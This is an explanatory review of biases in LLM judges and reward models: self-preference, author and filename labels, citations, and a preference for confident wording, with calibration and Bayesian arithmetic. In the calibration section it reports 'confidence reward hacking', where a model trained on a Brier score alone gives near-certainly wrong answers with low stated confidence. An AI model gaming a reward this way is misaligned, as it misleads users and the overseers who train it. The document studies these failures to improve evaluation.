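| Gemini | 5.601 | 5.877 | −0.276 |

If *r* is GPT's advantage in reputation over Gemini and *s* is the bonus for the model the judge was told it was, then *r* + *s* = 0.120 and *r* − *s* = −0.276, so *s* = 0.198 and *r* = −0.078. GPT-4o rated Gemini's name slightly higher, but the bonus for its assigned identity was larger on average. In a word-association task, the preference for the assigned identity extended to an invented model called Kingo, which had no reputation.

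### From story constraints to ordinary answers

Selections of story constraints contain no prose, reasoning or facts to check. A judge with a reference answer might ignore an "own" label, and a judge that reads full answers has many more clues to who wrote them. Chae and colleagues also tested something closer to ordinary text by having their ten models write 90 research proposals. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote them all in a uniform style, and the judges scored 85 matched pairs under both labels.

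Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Uniform favouritism would have raised feasibility too. Perhaps judges that rated a proposal as more novel also rated it as harder to carry out.

Blind self-preference, which had vanished on average for eight of the judges of story constraints, is plain to see in ordinary medical answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. They compared the ranks that one answer received:

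self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average difference was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Without the scoring criteria, the average difference was nearly the same, at 1.26 places.

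Differences in quality can't explain this, because each comparison is between rankings of the same answer. Noise could explain part of it for weak models. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers at 4.5 on average, which would look like favouritism if the other judges ranked them near the bottom, as they did with the two Qwen models' answers. Noise can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges ranked near the middle.

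The judges may still differ in their standards. A model whose standard for a good medical answer is thorough sourcing will write thoroughly sourced answers and also rate such answers highly, whoever wrote them. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished the physician review that could show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other seven judges rated its answers more accurately.

On 200 of the questions, they also showed the judges which model had written each answer. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The effect of a name's general reputation mostly cancels out here, because all the judges see the name, including the model that wrote the answer. The fall need not conflict with Chae and colleagues' experiment, in which the "own" label added 0.43 points, because a model's name tells a judge that an answer is its own only if the judge correctly identifies which model it is, and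 GPT-4o, for one, did not.

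## Author details, dates and filenames attached to unchanged text

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) attached six kinds of invented label to fixed pairs of texts. The labels gave each text's source or date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

### Labels swapped between two fixed texts

Half of the 200 pairs were explanations of similar length (within about 20%) from a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. The other half were short stories from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing. Six models released in 2024 or 2025 judged which text in each pair was better. One sentence about each text appeared below the pair, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)" for one text and a matching sentence that dated the other to 1950.

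Each judge saw every pair twice, with the texts in the same order but the labels swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first text when it had the first-named label than when it had the other label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950, explanations | 2025 over 1950, stories | Educated over uneducated author, explanations | Educated over uneducated author, stories | Human over LLM, explanations | Human over LLM, stories |
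|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 31 | 36 | 35 | 21 | 45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 29 | 51 | 74 | 7 | 25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 71 | 32 | 65 | 6 | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 14 | 36 | 46 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3 Haiku's 71 points mean that it picked whichever story had the 2025 label in at least 71 of the 100 pairs. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that labels matter more for stories than for factual explanations. On average, that holds for education, source and age, but not for dates. Five of the six judges responded less to dates on stories than to dates on factual explanations, and only Claude 3 Haiku responded more.

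All six judges also favoured older authors, by 7 to 31 points. Gender and ethnicity made little net difference. The gender effect ranged from 6 points in favour of women to 4 in favour of men. Five of the six judges leaned towards stories labelled as written by a Black author, by 3 to 8 points, but with only 100 pairs, an effect of that size in one judge could easily be chance.

Marioriyad and colleagues report that source labels were favoured in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The evidence for ranking experts above other humans is weak. On explanations, GPT-4o favoured an expert over an unknown source by 18 points and a human over an unknown source by 7, but they report no test of an expert against an ordinary human. "An unknown source" is also a poor placebo label, since it may sound suspicious. They don't report results for unlabelled pairs either, so the 2025 label may have helped,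 the 1950 label may have hurt, or both.

### Two definitions of a verdict shift

Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure, the verdict shift rate, in two different ways. In the text, they define it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, which is the same as the verdict switch rate used for EMBER. In a table caption, they define it as a difference in selection rates. The tables must contain the second quantity, because some of the entries for gender and ethnicity are negative and a share can't be negative.

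*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports that GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when that explanation was labeled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labeled 1950. The 30 points in the table are the difference between these two rates.

Let *n* be the share of pairs in which the judge picks whichever text has the new label, and *o* the share in which it picks whichever has the old one. Then

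- difference in selection rates = *n* − *o*
- verdict switch rate = *n* + *o*

GPT-4o's verdict switch rate could be anywhere from 30% to 86%. It would be 30% if no verdict followed the old label (*o* = 0). The judge rejected the first explanation in 28% of pairs even when it had the new label, so *o* can be at most 28%, which would make *n* 58% and the switch rate 86%. The true rate is probably nearer the bottom of that range, since a judge that prefers new texts on most questions is unlikely to prefer old ones on many others, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine it.

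The distinction matters most when the difference is close to zero. Claude 3 Haiku's score for gender on stories was −6. The model could have followed the female label in 6% of pairs and the male label in none, or the female label in 26% and the male label in 20%. In the second case, nearly half of its verdicts would have depended on the gender label. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are "effectively insensitive" to gender, but their measure shows only that the judges had no strong overall preference for one gender.

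### Labels that the explanations leave out

Each judge also gave a short reason for its choice, and Marioriyad and colleagues counted how often the reason mentioned the label. When the dates were attached to explanations, four of the six judges never mentioned them. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, but the date affected their choices about as much as it affected the other judges' choices. On stories, no judge mentioned the date in more than 5% of its reasons. The date determined Claude 3 Haiku's choice in at least 71 pairs of stories, but none of its 200 reasons mentioned it.

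A mention doesn't prove influence either. On explanations, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but its net preference was only 3 points. Anyone who looked for bias by reading the reasons would have suspected ethnicity and missed the dates on stories, which had a large net effect.

A source label that changes 6 verdicts in 100 leaves the judge little reason to mention it in the other 94, which explains some of the missing mentions. Counting mentions only in pairs where the verdict changed would be a fairer test. The judge also had to give its choice before its reason, so the verdict was already fixed when it wrote the reason. These reasons are therefore closer to after-the-fact justifications than to a chain of thought, which is what Marioriyad and colleagues call them. A judge that reasoned before choosing might mention the label more often, or might be influenced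 by it less.

### The author's university and career

LLM reviewers of scientific papers sometimes mention who wrote them. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 252 conference submissions under invented authors, changing only the author's university, gender, career stage or publication record. One model wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Another wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

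They compared the ratings each paper received under eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which had the largest gap, rated accepted papers higher under the higher-ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons, lower in 7.4%, and the same in the rest. Eight other models also tended to favor the higher-ranked universities. A long publication record and a senior post generally raised ratings too, while the results for gender were mixed.

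For the seven models whose probabilities they could read, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues also calculated a finer "soft" rating:

soft rating = Σ *r* × P(*r*)

where P(*r*) is the probability the model gives to each whole-number rating *r* from 1 to 10. The gap now looked dramatic. For accepted papers, the small model Ministral 8B had favoured the higher-ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons of ordinary ratings, but it did so in 68.6% of comparisons of soft ratings.

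They describe this as a hidden bias that later training may have masked. Rounding explains it at least as well. If a model gives a paper a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7 with one university listed, and 62% and 38% with another, the ordinary rating is 6 both times. The soft ratings are 6.40 and 6.38, which counts as a win for the first university. As with GPT-4o-mini's preference for assertive wording, tiny differences can produce a large share of wins.

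The effect on decisions gives a better idea of how large the bias is. One model, QwQ 32B, would have accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers under a highly ranked university and 17.5% under a lower-ranked one. It would have rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers under the highly ranked university and 7.9% under the lower-ranked one. The university changed the outcome for roughly one in 25 of the rejected papers and one in 20 of the accepted ones.

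Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that author details had no effect on two models' reviews. The models reviewed 165 papers with the authors hidden, listed at prestigious institutions, or listed at invented minor ones. The average scores, in that order, were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 from one model, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 from the other. Author details also made the models no better or worse at finding errors that Alharbi had planted in some of the papers.

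This is weak evidence that the model reviewers were fair, because their scores also barely differed between strong and weak papers. When the models read only the text, their average scores for accepted, borderline and rejected papers all fell between 7.0 and 7.2. Human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for the clear rejections to 6.8 for the clear acceptances. Scores as uniform as the models' would show little bias even if author details affected their judgment.

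Recommendations to accept or reject can reveal bias that quality scores don't. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), an LLM reviewer recommended rejection about 25% less often when it was shown who had written the paper. It was more likely to recommend rejecting papers from less prestigious institutions, although it gave them almost the same quality scores as papers from prestigious ones. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, also found systematic bias when they attached invented CVs or famous names to abstracts.

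An author's name can sway human reviewers a great deal. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent out one paper under a prominent author's name, under a little-known author's name or with no name. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw the prominent name, 65% who saw the little-known name and 48% who saw no name. Compared with the anonymous version, the prominent name lowered rejections by 25 percentage points and the little-known name raised them by 17. Part of the difference may come from who agreed to review, since more people accepted the invitation when they saw the prominent name. Tests on LLM judges avoid that problem because the judges can't decline to review.

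### References and lists

References are also a kind of label, because they can change while an answer's text stays the same. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links from other people's questions.

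People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones, even though both kinds of link appeared as bare numerals. Participants could see a web address only by moving the mouse over a numeral, which they did for about one in ten answers (193 of 1,976). The difference may come from those few answers, or from people who noticed one irrelevant link and then distrusted the rest. The main comparison also treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the evidence for all these effects is weaker than the printed p-values suggest.

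When people checked a random link, their trust averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be chance. An irrelevant reference therefore raised trust among people who didn't check it and seems to have lowered it only slightly among those who did.

LLM judges without web access can't follow links. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, gave four judges 169 pairs of answers to scientific questions, then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair, leaving that answer's text and citation numbers unchanged. Judges chose the answer 5.9 to 20.1 points less often when its references had future publication years, wrong past years or titles with their words shuffled, but only 2 to 4 points less often when the web addresses were attached to the wrong titles.

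All four judges penalised wrong past years more than future ones, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, although a future year is obviously impossible and a wrong past year can look normal. The judges may have been penalising age rather than error, since a random past year will often make a recent paper look old, and Marioriyad and colleagues' judges were also biased against old dates. However, Hou and colleagues found no significant preference for newer references in a much larger collection of unaltered answers. Replacing each year with a wrong but similarly recent one would help show whether the judges were responding to age or error.

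Unmatched data don't show clearly whether people prefer answers with more or fewer citations. Hou and colleagues studied researchers comparing 12,249 pairs of answers and found that an answer with more citations was slightly less likely to win, after controlling for length, content and the variety of sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary users of search chatbots favoured answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). The two groups read different answers to different questions, so neither result isolates the effect of a reference.

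Formatting is harder to separate from the text, but a rewriter can turn a paragraph into a list and change little else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with RATE's double rewriting. Models preferred the list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred it too, so the bias is less serious than that figure suggests. The reward models disagreed with the majority of three people on only 12.6% of pairs, compared with more than half for vague answers and for answers full of jargon.

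Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models to resist each feature. This reduced the disagreement over vagueness by 22.8 points but raised the disagreement over lists from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training corrected a preference that people shared. In older, unmatched data, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people and GPT-4 both favoured lists and bold text, GPT-4 usually more strongly.

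### Six filenames for four documents

A filename is a less obvious label than a CV, and a judge can see it without anyone intending that. Leading economics journals began using an AI tool to check papers in 2026, which led Popov to ask whether a file's name could affect its mark. His first study used four texts he had written: an article on junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model exam answer about Cournot competition (a theory of rivalry between firms) and part of a popular book. He chose them partly because they were not very good, which left room for marks to rise.

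The judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each marked the writing quality of each of the four texts 152 times under each of six filenames, giving 10,944 marks in total. Popov used the judges through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models. OpenRouter removed the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename and the text into the prompt.

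The table shows how much each kind of filename changed the average mark out of 10, compared with the plain "Document.md". The figures follow from the comparisons Popov reports.

| Judge | "from_Sergey" | "from_Chen" | Judge's own family | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

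Most of these effects are no larger than 0.2 points, or 2% of the scale. But every mark fell between 2.5 and 6.8, which is less than half of the scale.

In one of Popov's headline comparisons, Sonnet scores the three AI names 0.12 points higher than "Sergey" and the plain filename together. The plain filename pulled that baseline down, because Sonnet gave higher marks to files with any name in them. Its averages for AI names and human names differ by only about 0.03 points, so the 0.12-point gap is not good evidence that it prefers AI authors. The other two judges clearly preferred the human names, by about 0.15 and 0.22 points. The form of the filename can't explain those gaps, because all the named files begin "Document_from_".

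### Opposite biases that cancel

The averages hide much larger effects on single texts. The table shows three of Popov's comparisons for each document.

| Document | Sonnet: rivals' names minus plain filename | Sonnet: own name minus rivals' names | Argon: "Chen" minus average of "Sergey" and plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Book | +0.52 | −0.56 | −0.23 |
| Chess | +0.77 | −0.49 | +0.08 |
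| Cournot | −0.07 | +0.75 | +0.17 |
| Average | +0.28 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

Sonnet marked the chess article 0.77 points higher when the filename named a rival model than when it named Sonnet. It also marked the book higher under a rival's name, but it marked the Cournot answer 0.75 points higher under its own. A study that used only the Cournot answer would have reported strong self-preference, and one that used only the book would have reported a strong preference for rivals.

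In the last column, the opposite effects almost cancel. Argon's average for "Chen" is 0.01 points below the comparison, which isn't statistically significant, but all four separate effects are. Using the name Chen lowers the book's score by about a quarter of a point and raises the Cournot answer's score by a sixth, so the small average difference doesn't mean the judge ignores names.

These effects are too large to be noise in the marks, since most have a standard error of about 0.02 or 0.03 points with 152 repeats. They can also affect a ranking. Sonnet's average marks for its best and worst documents were 1.9 points apart, and changing only the filename moved the book's mark by up to 0.85 points, or about 44% of that gap.

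### Persistent and document-specific bias

Popov separates the two kinds of effect by treating a mark as a sum:

mark = quality of the document + *p* + *s* + noise

The persistent bias *p* depends only on the filename, and is the same for every document. The document-specific bias *s* depends on the combination of filename and document. The persistent share is then

share = Var(*p*) / [Var(*p*) + Var(*s*)]

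where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. For Sonnet, *p* had a standard deviation of 0.11 points and *s* one of 0.22, so the share is 0.0121 / (0.0121 + 0.0484), or about 20%. (Popov's unrounded figures give 19%.) The other four fifths of the variation depended on which document had which name.

Four documents are too few to estimate this well, and texts written by one person might be unusual. For the second study, Popov therefore had three language models each write one text for each of 30 briefs, on subjects from eigenvalues to a week of student meals. The same three judges each marked all 90 texts 12 times under each of eight filenames, giving 25,920 marks. The two new filenames ended in "_from_Catherine" and "_v2". The table gives the persistent share in each study, with 95% intervals in brackets.

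| Judge | Four human texts | 90 AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51 to 95) | 64% (59 to 70) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10 to 88) | 18% (13 to 26) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53 to 92) | 63% (58 to 69) |

The shares hardly changed, and the intervals became much narrower. Popov writes that the context-specific bias has an impact "at least as big" as the permanent bias. That is true of Sonnet, but the permanent bias was larger for the other two judges.

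Subtracting each filename's average effect from the marks would remove nearly two thirds of the filename variance for Sol and Argon, but less than a fifth for Sonnet. Removing the filename before the judge sees it is simpler and eliminates all of this variance.

It is less clear why the document matters so much. A name may suit some texts better than others; an AI, for example, may seem a likely author of a competent exam answer. Or Sonnet's marks may shift unpredictably with any small change to the prompt, regardless of what the name means. The "_v2" filename could help to decide between these explanations because it names nobody. If it changes the marks of individual documents as much as the authors' names do, the names themselves are probably not the cause. Popov shows the marks for that filename only in a chart and doesn't analyse them separately.

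Averages can hide the same kind of variation in the other experiments. Alharbi's averages were equal for prestigious and minor institutions, but a famous university could still have helped some papers and hurt others. Neither the averages nor the overall test of error detection would show this.

In the second study, all three judges scored files with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with human names. Sol and Argon scored the AI-named files lower on all 30 briefs, and Sonnet did so on 26. Argon scored texts from its own family 0.16 points higher when the filename named that family instead of a rival. For Sol and Sonnet, the increase was 0.02 points each.

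The writing itself influenced the marks more than the name did. Under the plain filename, Popov predicted each judge's marks for its own family's texts from how generous the judge was and how good the writing model's texts usually were. Sol's marks were 0.34 points above the prediction, Argon's were 0.55 above, and Sonnet's were 0.28 below. Hiding the filename would not remove these differences.

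### Three ways to deliver one file

Popov also tried changing how the text reached the judge. This was a small extra test, with only Sonnet and only the Cournot answer.

| Delivery | Plain filename | Filename naming Claude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt, through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| Text in the prompt, through Claude's own software | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| Uploaded file, through Claude's own software | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

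The same judge gave the same answer a large bonus, no bonus or a penalty for the name, depending on how the text was delivered. Delivery affected the mark more than the filename did. With the plain filename, moving the text from OpenRouter to Claude's own software raised the mark by 2.01 points.

In Claude's own software, another model, Claude Opus, started each copy of Sonnet, the tools and surrounding instructions were different, and Sonnet had to use a tool to open uploaded files. Any of these differences could have caused the change, and Popov doesn't give the number of repeats behind these averages. Still, a journal whose software uploads files could not assume that the effects Popov measured through OpenRouter would have the same size or direction in its own system.

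## When a preference for confident wording or a named source is a bias

Hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones, and some authors know more than others, so an evaluator that gives hesitant or anonymous answers lower marks may be reasoning well. A matched answer set could make this reasoning look like bias, because the experimenter has broken the usual link between wording and accuracy, or attached a false label, and the evaluator cannot know this. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the evaluator can find out about the answer and what it has been asked to judge.

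### Scoring confidence against the outcome

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability *p* was from the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose readers take the assertive version of an answer to mean 95% confidence and the hedged version to mean 60%.

| | Assertive (95%) | Hedged (60%) |
|---|---|---|
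| Right answer | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Wrong answer | 0.9025 | 0.36 |

The assertive version scores better when the answer is right, and the hedged version scores better when it is wrong. A judge that rewards calibration should share these preferences, so favouring assertive wording among correct answers is not enough to show bias. Favouring it whether the answer is right or wrong is evidence of bias.

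An evaluator that isn't sure whether an answer is right can use the same score. If it gives the answer a probability *q* of being right, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* = *q*, so writers do best by stating the probability they believe. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. The two wordings score equally well when the answer has a 77.5% chance of being right, halfway between 60% and 95%. An evaluator should therefore prefer the assertive version if it gives the answer a 90% chance of being right, and the hedged version if it gives it 70%.

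The Brier score alone can reward useless answers, although *RL-ARC* (2026) describes proper scoring rules as a way to unify accuracy and calibration. A wrong answer stated with 5% confidence scores 0.0025, the same as a right answer stated with 95%. A model trained only on this score could do well by giving answers that are almost certainly wrong and stating very low confidence in them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can arise on practical datasets.

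*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids the problem by training models on correctness and calibration together:

reward = correctness − Brier score

Correctness is 1 or 0. A model that honestly states its confidence *q* has an expected reward of *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under this rule, a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, however either is worded. Even a right answer given with 5% confidence scores 0.0975, while no wrong answer scores above zero.

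### Reward models that favour confidence in bad answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a preference that does ignore quality. They used RewardBench, a test for reward models made of pairs with a better and a worse answer. They made two copies of the same answer and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one and "Confidence: 2" to the other, with the numbers drawn at random from 7 to 10 and from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. (The worse answer in a pair isn't always false, so this matches the rows of the Brier table only roughly.)

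Their remedy was to train a reward model to have both of the preferences in that table. If *R* is its score, the training minimises the average of

−log σ(*R*(better, high) − *R*(better, low)) − log σ(*R*(worse, low) − *R*(worse, high))

where "high" and "low" are the stated confidence and σ converts a difference into a number between 0 and 1. The total falls when the model scores a better answer higher with high confidence and a worse answer higher with low confidence. The retrained model did prefer low confidence on the worse answers.

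Fein and colleagues' reward models had the same fault with ordinary hedges, and GPT-4o-mini had it to a much smaller extent in Datta and Baitalik's test.

An evaluator could also show this pattern because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If poor arithmetic leads it to give both 53 and 51 an 80% chance of being the right prime number, it should prefer the assertive version of each, because 80% is above the break-even point. Its verdicts on the unmarked answers can rule this explanation out.

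### Evidence that costs nothing to fake

Confidence can be excellent evidence of accuracy. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* reports that Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed studies of adult eyewitnesses and found that identifications made with high confidence were 95% to 100% correct in most cases. But this applies to laboratory studies with "pristine" conditions. Wixted and Wells describe how poor police practice can destroy the link between confidence and accuracy. For example, an officer tells a hesitant witness who picked the wrong person that they picked the right one. The witness is then surer the next time someone asks, and the jury sees an honest, confident witness.

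Language models' phrases of confidence are much weaker evidence. In Sadi and colleagues' data, even unhedged answers were right only about 60% of the time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated the internal confidence that models associate with each phrase. The models ranked the phrases somewhat consistently across tasks but struggled to keep the levels of confidence distinct. Some of the phrases may be little more than imitation of training data. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that most epistemic markers expressed certainty in three of the four datasets it examined, all of which are used to teach models to follow instructions.

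A reader who can't check an answer has reason to use even a weak clue to its accuracy. Such a clue is much less useful to a judge whose scores train a model, because the model can change its wording without becoming more accurate. If confident wording earns a higher score, the model will learn to use it everywhere, and such wording will no longer be a sign of accuracy. Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of models before and after training on human preferences. The models' stated confidence varied widely before training and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

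They also showed that the reward model's preference contributes to this. They trained models on the same prompts with either the original or the corrected reward model, and the corrected one produced better calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B trained with the corrected reward model had a calibration error 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than with standard training.

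### Confident advisers and mistaken witnesses

Psychologists debated the value of confidence long before LLM judges existed. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

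Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) adds that there were 24 stocks, that both advisers got the same number right, and that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. By the Brier score, that is the wrong choice. If both were right on 16 stocks, for example, an adviser who was always 70% sure would average 0.22 and one who was always 95% sure would average 0.30.

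Price and Stone explain the preference by a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct judgements the students thought the advisers had made. This effect is harder to defend than trusting confidence when there is no other evidence, because it distorted the students' view of the evidence they had.

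Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that people can also hold confidence against a speaker. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in more detail in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and in half of the versions the witness got the time of the thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the confident witness more credible when the witness got the time right, but the uncertain witness more credible when the witness got it wrong. A prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted being unsure was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no mistake.

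In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first, they believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reconcile the two lines of research by arguing that people assume confidence is a valid clue until they see evidence of how well it matches accuracy. Using that evidence takes some effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. The first was confident both times, and the second only when right. Adults later believed the second witness, but adults under mental load and children aged five and six believed the first.

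### When people can see whether an adviser was right

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the explanation directly. They had 184 people estimate strangers' weights from photographs after a fictional adviser suggested a ten-pound range. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants learned the true weight each time. The table compares their ratings of the adviser's credibility with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, calculated from the advisers' average confidence.

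| Adviser | Credibility rating | Correctness minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% confident | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, 30% confident | 3.67 | 0.51 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | 2.84 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, 95% confident | 2.23 | −0.90 |

The two columns rank the advisers in the same order. High confidence raised the ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones, so these people had the preferences that Leng and colleagues' reward models lacked. They also gave credit for being right, whereas the Brier score alone would have put the hesitant adviser who was wrong (0.09) ahead of the hesitant one who was right (0.49).

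In a second study, 377 people did the same task with free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, no feedback, or feedback in exchange for one of the lottery tickets they could earn. The table shows how far they moved from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
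| For sale, never bought | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| For sale, bought | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Without feedback, people followed the confident adviser much further, whether the advice was right or wrong. Confidence made no significant difference among people who got free feedback or those who chose to buy it, but the buyers may have been more careful to begin with. The comparison between free feedback and no feedback is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random.

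The feedback came after each final estimate, so people used it to judge the adviser and not to check the current advice. An LLM judge that sees each answer in a new conversation has no record of how accurate a source has been. Unless it has a reference answer or can work out the correct one, it is in the same position as the people who got no feedback.

People were also less likely to check a confident adviser. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Relying on confidence may be reasonable for someone who can't check, but here the adviser's confidence also made people less likely to find out that it was unjustified.

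*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more from one prediction to the next.

### What an author's name should change

Authorship can be evidence too. Suppose a reader wants to know whether two medicines are safe together and can't check the answer, but knows that pharmacists get such questions right 90% of the time and anonymous forum users 60% (both numbers are invented). If the answers are truthfully labeled, the reader should trust a pharmacist's answer 30 percentage points more than a forum user's, and ignoring the labels would mean losing useful information.

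Now suppose the reader can do a quick check that passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, passing multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 95/10, and failing multiplies them by 5/90. The pharmacist's answer starts at odds of 9 to 1, and the forum user's at 1.5 to 1.

| What the reader knows | Pharmacist's answer is right | Forum user's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
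| Label only | 90% | 60% |
| Label, and the quick check passed | 98.8% | 93.4% |
| Label, and the quick check failed | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| Label, and the answer matches a reliable reference | 100% | 100% |

A passed check shrinks the gap from 30 points to about 5, and a reliable reference removes it. After a failed check, the gap is still nearly 26 points, because the failure is more likely to be a mistake when the author is usually right. So the label should lose influence only to the extent that the check is reliable.

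By this standard, some of the lower trust in health answers labelled as AI-written could be reasonable, since few readers can verify medical advice just by reading it. A preference for a text labelled as human-written is much harder to defend when the question is whether the text contains the letter "e", which any reader can check. The author must also be relevant to the question, and a surname in a filename gives no information about whether an answer on Cournot competition is right.

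When a test compares sources, the judge should not use an answer's source as a clue to its quality, even if the clue is reliable. If the purpose is to find out whether pharmacists or forum users give better answers, a judge that favours pharmacists because of their past record will produce a result that partly repeats that record. The same applies to a judge that compares language models and can see their names. Hiding the names removes some information about each answer, but it keeps the judge's existing beliefs about the sources out of the comparison.

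### The question the evaluator has to answer

EMBER's judges had to decide whether an answer was correct, so tone shouldn't have counted as a merit. They also had a reference answer, so they didn't need tone as a clue to correctness. This is why Lee and colleagues set the ideal change in accuracy at zero. That standard is stricter than calibration. A judge that rejects a wrong answer because it hedges is right for a bad reason, and the same habit will make it reject correct answers that hedge.

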